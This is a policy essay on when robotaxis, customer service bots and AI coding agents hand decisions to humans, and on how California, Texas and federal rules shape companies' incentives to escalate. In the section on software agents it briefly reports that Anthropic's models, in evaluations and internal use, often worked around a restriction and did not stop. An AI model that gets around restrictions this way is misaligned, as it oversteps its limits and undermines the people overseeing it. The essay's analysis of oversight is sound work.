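Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 over how its cars respond to manual commands, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. The collision suggests that the cars still have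 trouble with the kind of scene where a second opinion would be useful. It is not evidence that the reduced checks did harm, because the published account does not mention a dark signal or a request to an agent.

### Closed freeway lanes

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had been offering passengers freeway trips in California for only a year. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its other markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

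Waymo's recall filings describe at least 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones during 2026.

| Date | Place | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | The car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane |
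| October 1 to November 6 | Not stated | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| November 9 | Probably near Burlingame, California | 3 | Cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed |

Sataua dates the Burlingame entries to November 5. November 9 is more likely, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places them in the previous week. The DMV also cited a car that tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on another freeway. That car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

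Waymo tried to fix the problem twice before the ban. After the May incidents, it stopped driving on freeways, changed its software, and began to return on June 25, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Sataua dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July, so the cars may have driven empty at first. On November 6, Waymo released another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the later recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes.

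### Did the freeway cars ask anyone?

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) cites construction zones as an example of the tricky situations in which Waymo's cars request guidance. But Waymo's published account of the April and May incidents does not indicate that any car asked for guidance before it entered a closed area.

The account gives two causes. The first is that the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize the ramp closure signs. A car that misses the signs treats the ramp as open, so nothing triggers a request for help. Koopman warned about this danger. Lowering the escalation threshold would not help much, because the car's estimate of its chance of error is wrong.

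The second cause is that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car might have detected the cones but rated a truck in the next lane as more dangerous. By then it would have been too late to ask for help, because a car at 65 mph travels about 950 feet in ten seconds and would pass the cones before even a quick answer arrived. The car would have to ask when it detected the first warning sign. If that sign were one mile before the cones, the agent would have 55 seconds to answer, which should be enough.

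Asking that early would produce many unnecessary requests but could still be worth the money. If only 1 in 1,000 early requests prevented a car from entering a closed lane, and each request cost 25 cents, preventing one entry would cost $250. If 1 in 100 entries led to a collision that did $1 million of harm, preventing an entry would be worth $10,000 on average, or 40 times what it cost.

The 1-in-100 figure is a guess, and there are too few recorded incidents to improve on it. Waymo says none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury. But if each incident had a 10% chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing none in 11. The real chance per incident could be 10% or far below 1%.

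Waymo's fix for the May incidents included some extra help from people. The updated cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and operational changes allow "more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered one. A car could also ask for help when it first detects a possible zone, but the recall report mentions extra remote help only for cars already inside. If that is how it works in practice, the cars may be asking too late.

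Press accounts of one robotaxi ride in the Bay Area do not show whether the car asked for help before it entered a closed lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger, who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* says a remote operator reportedly intervened during the ride.

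Two other recalls fit under-escalation somewhat better, because the cars had already detected the hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars on faster roads that might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off too early. In both cases, a car could have stopped and asked for help. But stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, and asking doesn't always help. In Austin, an agent's wrong answer led a car to pass a school bus that was loading.

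The freeway incidents therefore seem to have happened mainly because the software perceived and judged situations poorly. No public document suggests that Waymo reduced freeway requests for help to save money, and the wages involved would be trivial compared with what it has lost. Its remedy for the November recall, at least for now, is to keep its driverless cars off freeways. If Waymo had expected this, it would have had a strong reason to let its cars ask for help more often.

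### Uber's test car in Tempe

An Uber test car with a safety operator in the driver's seat struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of March 18, 2018, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

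The software determined that it needed to brake hard only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because the system often raised false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked the danger, a delay called action suppression. A car at 40 mph travels almost 60 feet in that time. The operator got a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

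A warning to a safety operator is a kind of request for help, and Uber had made its system slower to send one. The aim of avoiding false alarms was legitimate, since they make a car brake for no reason and can teach an operator to ignore warnings. But the design relied on the operator in an emergency while leaving her almost no time to respond. The NTSB found that the immediate reason she failed to see Herzberg in time was that she had been looking at her phone.

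Uber had also reduced the number of people in its test cars. Until the fall of 2017, one employee watched the road and another recorded information about the drive. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. The change presumably saved money, and it removed a colleague who might have noticed that the operator was looking at her phone. We can't know whether a second employee would have prevented the crash, since that person might have been typing notes at the time.

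The NTSB blamed the crash partly on Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency. Given Bainbridge's work, such complacency is to be expected in people who watch a machine for hours. Uber later restored the second employee and removed the delay. The case shows that suppressing alerts while cutting staff can be deadly. It is weaker evidence about today's robotaxis, which are far more capable and do not rely on a person to brake in an emergency.

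### Customer service bots and containment

Many companies judge their customer service bots by containment, the share of contacts that never reach a human employee. Containment rises when a bot solves more problems, but it also rises when more customers give up. Suppose 100 customers contact a bot, which solves 50 of their problems and passes 20 customers to staff, while the other 30 give up. Containment is 80%. If the company then makes staff harder to reach and 10 of those 20 customers give up too, containment rises to 90%, although the bot still solves only 50 problems.

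A manager who has to meet a containment target therefore has a reason to make the bot ask for help too rarely. The company saves an employee's time whenever the bot keeps a contact from reaching staff, while the customer suffers most of the harm if the problem goes unsolved. Unlike a cyclist injured by a robotaxi, a dissatisfied customer can switch to another company. That limits the problem more for an online shop than for a bank that holds the customer's mortgage.

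Unresolved problems seem to be common. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that self-service had fully resolved only 14% of their issues, and only 36% of those they considered very simple. These figures cover websites and help pages as well as bots, and today's bots are much better than those of 2023. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2023 that some bank customers got stuck in loops with chatbots that could neither solve their problem nor connect them to a person.

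The payments company Klarna provides unusually direct evidence that cost was the cause. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, which suggested that the assistant was solving problems and not just keeping customers from reaching human agents. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

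Klarna's case comes close to meeting both conditions, because its chief executive blamed cost for the decline in quality. But he didn't say how many customers were left with unsolved problems or how badly they were affected. Klarna had replaced too many people, but that doesn't mean it should have replaced none, and it kept using AI for most of its customer service.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a similar decision much faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking managers to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and conceded that the jobs were not redundant. The bank had overestimated its bot, and the staff shortage became obvious within weeks because callers had to wait. If the bot had ended those calls without solving the callers'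 problems, the bank might have taken much longer to notice.

Facebook's 2019 cuts to hate speech review are a similar case. Saving money was clearly a motive, but nobody outside the company could measure the harm. Evidence that cost reduced human help is generally easier to find than evidence of what happened to the people who didn't get it.

### When do AI software agents ask?

An AI coding agent carries out a task in many steps. To fix a bug, for example, it may read files, edit code and run tests. It can stop to ask the user a question, and the user can interrupt it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports data on both for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

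Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 5%. Experienced users may stop checking every step and intervene only when they see a problem, whereas users who approve each action have less need to interrupt.

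The agent asks more on harder tasks, which is reassuring, but we can't tell from the figures whether it asks often enough. Users who rarely interrupt may be satisfied, or they may not be watching. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare the results of similar tasks in which the agent did and did not ask. The data also come from models that have since been replaced.

The incentives here differ from those of a robotaxi company. Most questions take up the user's own time, and the user also bears much of the harm if the code is wrong, so a user who controls how often the agent asks has good reason to choose carefully. The developer's incentives are more mixed, because customers like agents that can work for hours without supervision, and a developer that wants to advertise this has a reason to train its agents to ask less. There appears to be no public evidence that Anthropic or its competitors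 have trained their agents to ask too rarely for this reason.

Agents also fail to ask because they don't realize they need help. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on programming tasks with important details missing. The agents had trouble telling vague instructions from complete ones, but did much better on the tasks when they asked for the missing details. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that when its models took unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, they had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

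*I Need Help!* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that turned plain-language questions into database queries and could ask a user for support. The study weighed the improvement from asking against the burden on the user. Many of the models could not tell when they needed support without outside feedback, such as the result of running their query. This fits DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's finding that models learn to weigh costs more easily than to judge their own accuracy.

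These experiments suggest that the price of help is often an easier problem than an agent's failure to recognize that it needs help. An agent that overestimates its accuracy will ask too rarely even if help is cheap, just as a Waymo car that has missed a closure sign will not contact a remote worker even if one is available.

### Can a good safety record settle the question?

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that its cars do not guess recklessly instead of asking for help. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Rates this low would be hard to achieve if the cars often proceeded in dangerous situations where they should have asked for help.

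Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the figures give only a partial picture because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Miles driven two years ago may reveal little about the current version. The data also end before the freeway incidents of October and November, and they combine all the roads Waymo drives on, so a problem confined to freeway construction zones could be serious there and barely affect the average.

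Crash rates also leave out some of the harm that asking for help could prevent. A car that drives past a loading school bus without hitting anyone, or that blocks an ambulance, does not add to the number of injury crashes. The 11 closed-lane entries in the fall would not have changed the 82% figure.

A more basic problem is that the record compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, while the right threshold for requesting help depends on comparing the same cars with and without additional requests. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 injury crashes and Waymo's cars have 18, and that another 100,000 requests, costing $25,000, would have prevented two of those 18. If an injury crash does $200,000 of harm, the cars asked too rarely, because $25,000 would have prevented $400,000 of harm. If the extra requests would have prevented no crashes or other harm, the cars already asked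 enough, but the record would show the same 82% fewer crashes than human drivers.

A fleet could also crash as often as human drivers do and still have the right threshold for requesting help, if its crashes happened too suddenly for a remote agent to prevent. More requests would add to its costs without preventing these crashes, so the fleet would need better software or a smaller operating area.

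The 82% in Waymo's record also includes whatever its agents contribute. Reimer said of these cars that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes". The figure therefore doesn't show what would happen if the cars asked for help more or less often. Waymo could learn more by having people review a random sample of the decisions in which a car came close to asking for help but went ahead alone.

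## Which rules would change the incentive to ask?

A rule that makes a company pay for more of the harm its systems cause gives it a reason to let them ask for help more often. A rule that charges for requests, or for the time cars spend waiting, has the opposite effect unless the company also pays for wrong decisions. California overhauled its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026, but the reports the new rules require leave out ordinary requests for remote help.

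### California's standards for remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had planned to require an individual permit for each remote assistant and remote driver. It dropped the requirement for assistants because they do not drive and often change jobs, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

Assistants still need training, certification and a valid driver's license. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign license counts, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so Waymo can keep using agents in the Philippines. Remote drivers must have held a license for three years and have no negligent-driving points on it. If these standards reduce wrong answers, they make it worthwhile for a car to ask for help more often.

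California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, requires a company's safety case to describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum latency. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the road. This requirement is the closest the rules come to addressing the threshold at which a car asks for help. The DMV learns how a car is supposed to decide when to ask, but not how often it asks.

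Since July 1, 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and over a voice link in the car. Whoever answers must know the car's situation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave.

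A San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo in December 2025, which would now break the 30-second limit. But the limit does not apply to requests from cars, so a company could meet it by moving agents from the cars to the telephones. This would save little money. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times that day, which is about five hours of work if each call takes ten minutes. Keeping two people on duty around the clock just for these calls would cost roughly half a million dollars a year at $30 an hour.

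### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California used to report each disengagement, meaning each time a test driver took over for safety or the technology failed. The DMV concluded that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The industry also collectively opposed the reports.

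The DMV's reason is good. A test driver who takes over early makes a company's record look worse, so the company could improve its record by telling drivers to wait longer. The public also lost little information about remote help from the change, because companies did not have to file disengagement reports for commercial service, and a car normally keeps its driving software on when it requests remote advice.

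Companies now report their mileage and three kinds of events instead.

| Event | What counts | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a travel lane, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Testing and commercial service |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and commercial service |
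| Hard braking | On a road with a limit of at least 35 mph, a car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or more and slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) | Testing only |

A company can lower its count of hard braking by making its cars slower to brake, so a delay like the one in Uber's test car in Tempe could improve its figures.

### Does a car that waits for advice count as immobilized?

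The definition requires someone to retrieve the car or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes, receives an answer and then drives on by itself does not meet the definition.

An earlier draft referred to "manual intervention", which some readers might have taken to include advice. The DMV replaced the phrase after companies asked what it meant. The DMV calls the change an expansion, but the new wording makes it clearer that advice alone does not count.

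This leaves out most of Waymo's 1,593 stops on the evening of the San Francisco power failure. Only about 4% would count as immobilizations, because in the other cases the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The California Assembly Transportation Committee nevertheless cites the power failure as an example of why the state needs these reports.

The reports should still be useful for the worst cases. They must include how long the car was stopped, what the company tried before someone drove the car, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements remain in force. These include its count of two-minute stoppages, which covers cars that needed only advice, though little of it is public.

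### Penalties for blocking the road

In September 2026 California enacted another law, SB 1246. The companies had opposed most of it in an earlier, much stricter form. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the March version, which required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. China had roughly the same rule for a long time.

A fixed ratio of agents to cars would probably make cars request help more often. The company has to pay the agents whether or not they are busy, so an extra request costs it almost nothing. But for a fleet of 3,000 cars, Waymo would have needed 1,000 agents on duty instead of 70, which would have added about $244 million a year at $30 an hour. It would still have needed 1,000 if better software had halved the number of requests.

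In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), Reason Foundation objected to the bill's rigid requirements and favored performance-based standards. That criticism is convincing for the ratio requirement. Companies also objected to a requirement that technicians reach any incident within ten minutes, since some California highway exits are more than 60 miles apart.

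The March version would also have required all remote staff to work in the United States and hold a California license, which would have made asking them for help more expensive. A 30-second answer costs about 8 cents at a wage of $10 an hour and 25 cents at $30.

The summary of the enacted law in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) does not include the ratio, and only remote drivers have to be in the United States. Companies must have enough "communications capacity" for the largest number of remote sessions they run at once. That might mean only network capacity, in which case companies would not have to hire extra agents. Companies must also send technicians to incidents immediately and give the DMV quarterly data on obstructions and response times. The DMV will publish summaries of the data. The law takes effect in July 2028.

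Cities and counties will be able to sue for civil penalties. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that penalties will apply, presumably under this law, when cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes during the power failure, which would apparently have been long enough for a penalty.

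The March version set a penalty of $1,000 for a drivable car that blocked the road for more than five minutes, and up to $10,000 for one that interfered with an emergency. If all 1,593 stops in San Francisco had lasted more than five minutes, the $1,000 penalties would have totaled $1.6 million. That is far more than the fares Waymo would have lost by suspending service, about $13,000 an hour, but much less than the $9 million a year it would cost to keep 35 extra agents on duty. Penalties of this size would give a company good reason to suspend service early, but not to keep staff on standby for a rare emergency.

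### Texas and Congress

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions one Waymo car that recently tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane and another that drove into floodwater. The new rules require licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A company whose license the state can withdraw has more to lose from a visible accident, which gives it some reason to have its cars ask for help more often.

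Federal proposals have made less progress. On March 31, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill with standards for remote operators' location, latency and qualifications, along with "robust reporting requirements". No such bill appears to have been introduced by early December. Markey's AV Safety Data Act, a separate bill introduced in January, would require companies to report their mileage and unplanned stoppages (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

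In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill on how driverless vehicles should behave around emergency crews. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it as a response to recent Waymo incidents. Congress could also weaken the existing rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February, would override state and local regulation of driverless vehicles, in the version the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined.

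### How each remedy moves the threshold

The earlier example can be used to compare these approaches. In it, a mistake does $1,000 of harm, an answer costs 50 cents, the people who answer are wrong 0.1% of the time, and the company bears a fifth of the harm. Suppose each request also delays other drivers, at a cost to them of $1. The car should then ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.25%.

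| Rule | Company's threshold |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.35% |
| Bad publicity or a penalty costs the company 50 cents per request | 0.60% |
| The company pays $1 per request for the delay | 0.85% |
| The company pays for all the harm from mistakes | 0.15% |
| The company pays for all the harm and the delay | 0.25% |
| The company pays for all the harm only if the car did not ask | 0.07% |

Publishing the raw number of requests, penalizing it, or charging for delay alone makes the original problem worse. A company can partly offset the delay charge by hiring. If it halves the delay by spending 10 cents more per request on staff, its threshold falls from 0.85% to 0.65%. That threshold is still much too high because the company still bears only a fifth of the harm from mistakes.

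Real penalties for blocked roads have a smaller effect on ordinary requests, which agents answer within seconds. If one request in 100,000 led to a $10,000 penalty, the penalty would average 10 cents per request. A car that acts without asking can also get stuck and block the road, so these penalties also discourage acting without asking.

Full liability works better, but if the company still ignores the delay to other drivers, its cars ask for help slightly too often. Liability also works only if victims sue and the company can pay. Before companies test vehicles in California, they must show that they can pay $5 million in damages, which is enough for most crashes but not the very worst. Insurance may weaken the incentive to ask, because a company whose cars ask too rarely saves money on agents immediately, while its premium rises only if the insurer finds out or claims increase.

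As the last row shows, a company that pays in full only for mistakes its cars make without asking can reduce what it owes by sending cases to people who are more likely to be wrong than the software. A company should therefore be just as responsible for a human agent's wrong answer, such as the one that sent a car past a school bus in Austin.

### What companies could report instead

A useful report would give the number of requests along with waiting times, wrong answers and the harmful decisions a car made without asking. The invented figures below, per million miles, show why it matters to include those decisions.

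| Measure | Before | After better software | After a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Requests that waited over two minutes | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful or illegal decisions made without asking | 10 | 8 | 20 |

Only the fourth measure distinguishes the company that improved its cars from the one that merely stopped its cars from asking for help. The first three improve equally in both cases.

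California already has a way to find some of these decisions. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The state has set no specific penalty for these notices. It could require the company to report with each one, and in crash reports, whether the car had asked for help beforehand and what answer it received.

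Police will miss most mistakes, so regulators would also need a random sample of decisions in which a car came close to requesting human help but proceeded without it. Reviewing 10,000 of them at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours and cost $2,500 at $30 an hour. Someone other than the company should choose the sample, and reviewers should see only the information the car had at the time, because a decision can look reckless once the outcome is known.

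The report would have to define a request carefully, counting the questions cars send separately from the questions people answer. The two counts would show whether a company was using a larger AI model to answer some questions before they reached its staff. The report should also include waiting times for the worst hour of the quarter, because an average would hide an evening like the one in San Francisco.

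### Are the numbers trade secrets?

The companies that refused to give Senator Markey their request rates had two main objections. In the collection of letters that begins with Interiano's, Waymo argued that the figures would give domestic and foreign competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress and expansion plans. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly and that companies' figures are not comparable, so publishing them could mislead people.

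Waymo's objection is reasonable for detailed figures. Requests broken down by city and hour could show a competitor where the software struggles and how many staff the service needs. A single national rate would reveal much less. If a competitor learned that Waymo's cars request help every 20 miles, it would know how far behind it was, but not how to catch up. Publishing the rate six months late would make it even less useful to competitors. If every company operating in the United States had to report, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, though a foreign competitor would still learn something without reporting its own figures.

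Nuro also warned of security risks. An attacker could use hourly staffing figures to choose when to overload a remote center, but a quarterly total would help little.

A regulator can make companies' figures easier to compare by setting a common definition. Presto reported a misleading "non-intervention" rate because it chose whose interventions to count. The DMV is already giving companies templates that specify each field and unit in the new reports, and it could do the same for requests for help. May Mobility says its rate changes quickly, which is a reason to date the figures and update them often. Even with a common definition, a shuttle on a fixed route would probably need less help than a taxi in San Francisco, so the figures would be better for tracking one company over time than for ranking several.

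Several companies objected mainly to publication. Waymo said it could not share the figures in a letter "without legal assurance of proper protections". Aurora offered a briefing that would protect its information, and Tesla said it was willing to discuss alternatives "through the appropriate channels". They could not easily object on the same grounds to a confidential report to a regulator. The California DMV says that exemptions from the state's public records law protect confidential business information, and that outside experts who review safety cases must agree to keep it secret.

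Confidentiality also has a safety advantage, because a company has less reason to reduce the number of requests to impress investors if they never see it. For the same reason, the regulator would have to avoid treating a high number as a failure in itself.

The disadvantage is that the public has to trust the regulator to notice a problem and act on it. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, as of June 2026 the DMV had acted against only two developers of driverless vehicles, Pony.ai and Cruise, since it first allowed testing. Until April it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act over smaller problems. It can now limit a company's fleet, area or hours instead, and in November it barred Waymo from freeways while letting its city service continue.

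SB 1246 is a workable compromise because companies will give the DMV detailed data and the public will see summaries. The legislature could add requests, waiting times and wrong answers to that data before the law takes effect in 2028. The DMV could then publish the share of wrong answers and the number of harmful decisions made without asking, while keeping the raw number of requests confidential.
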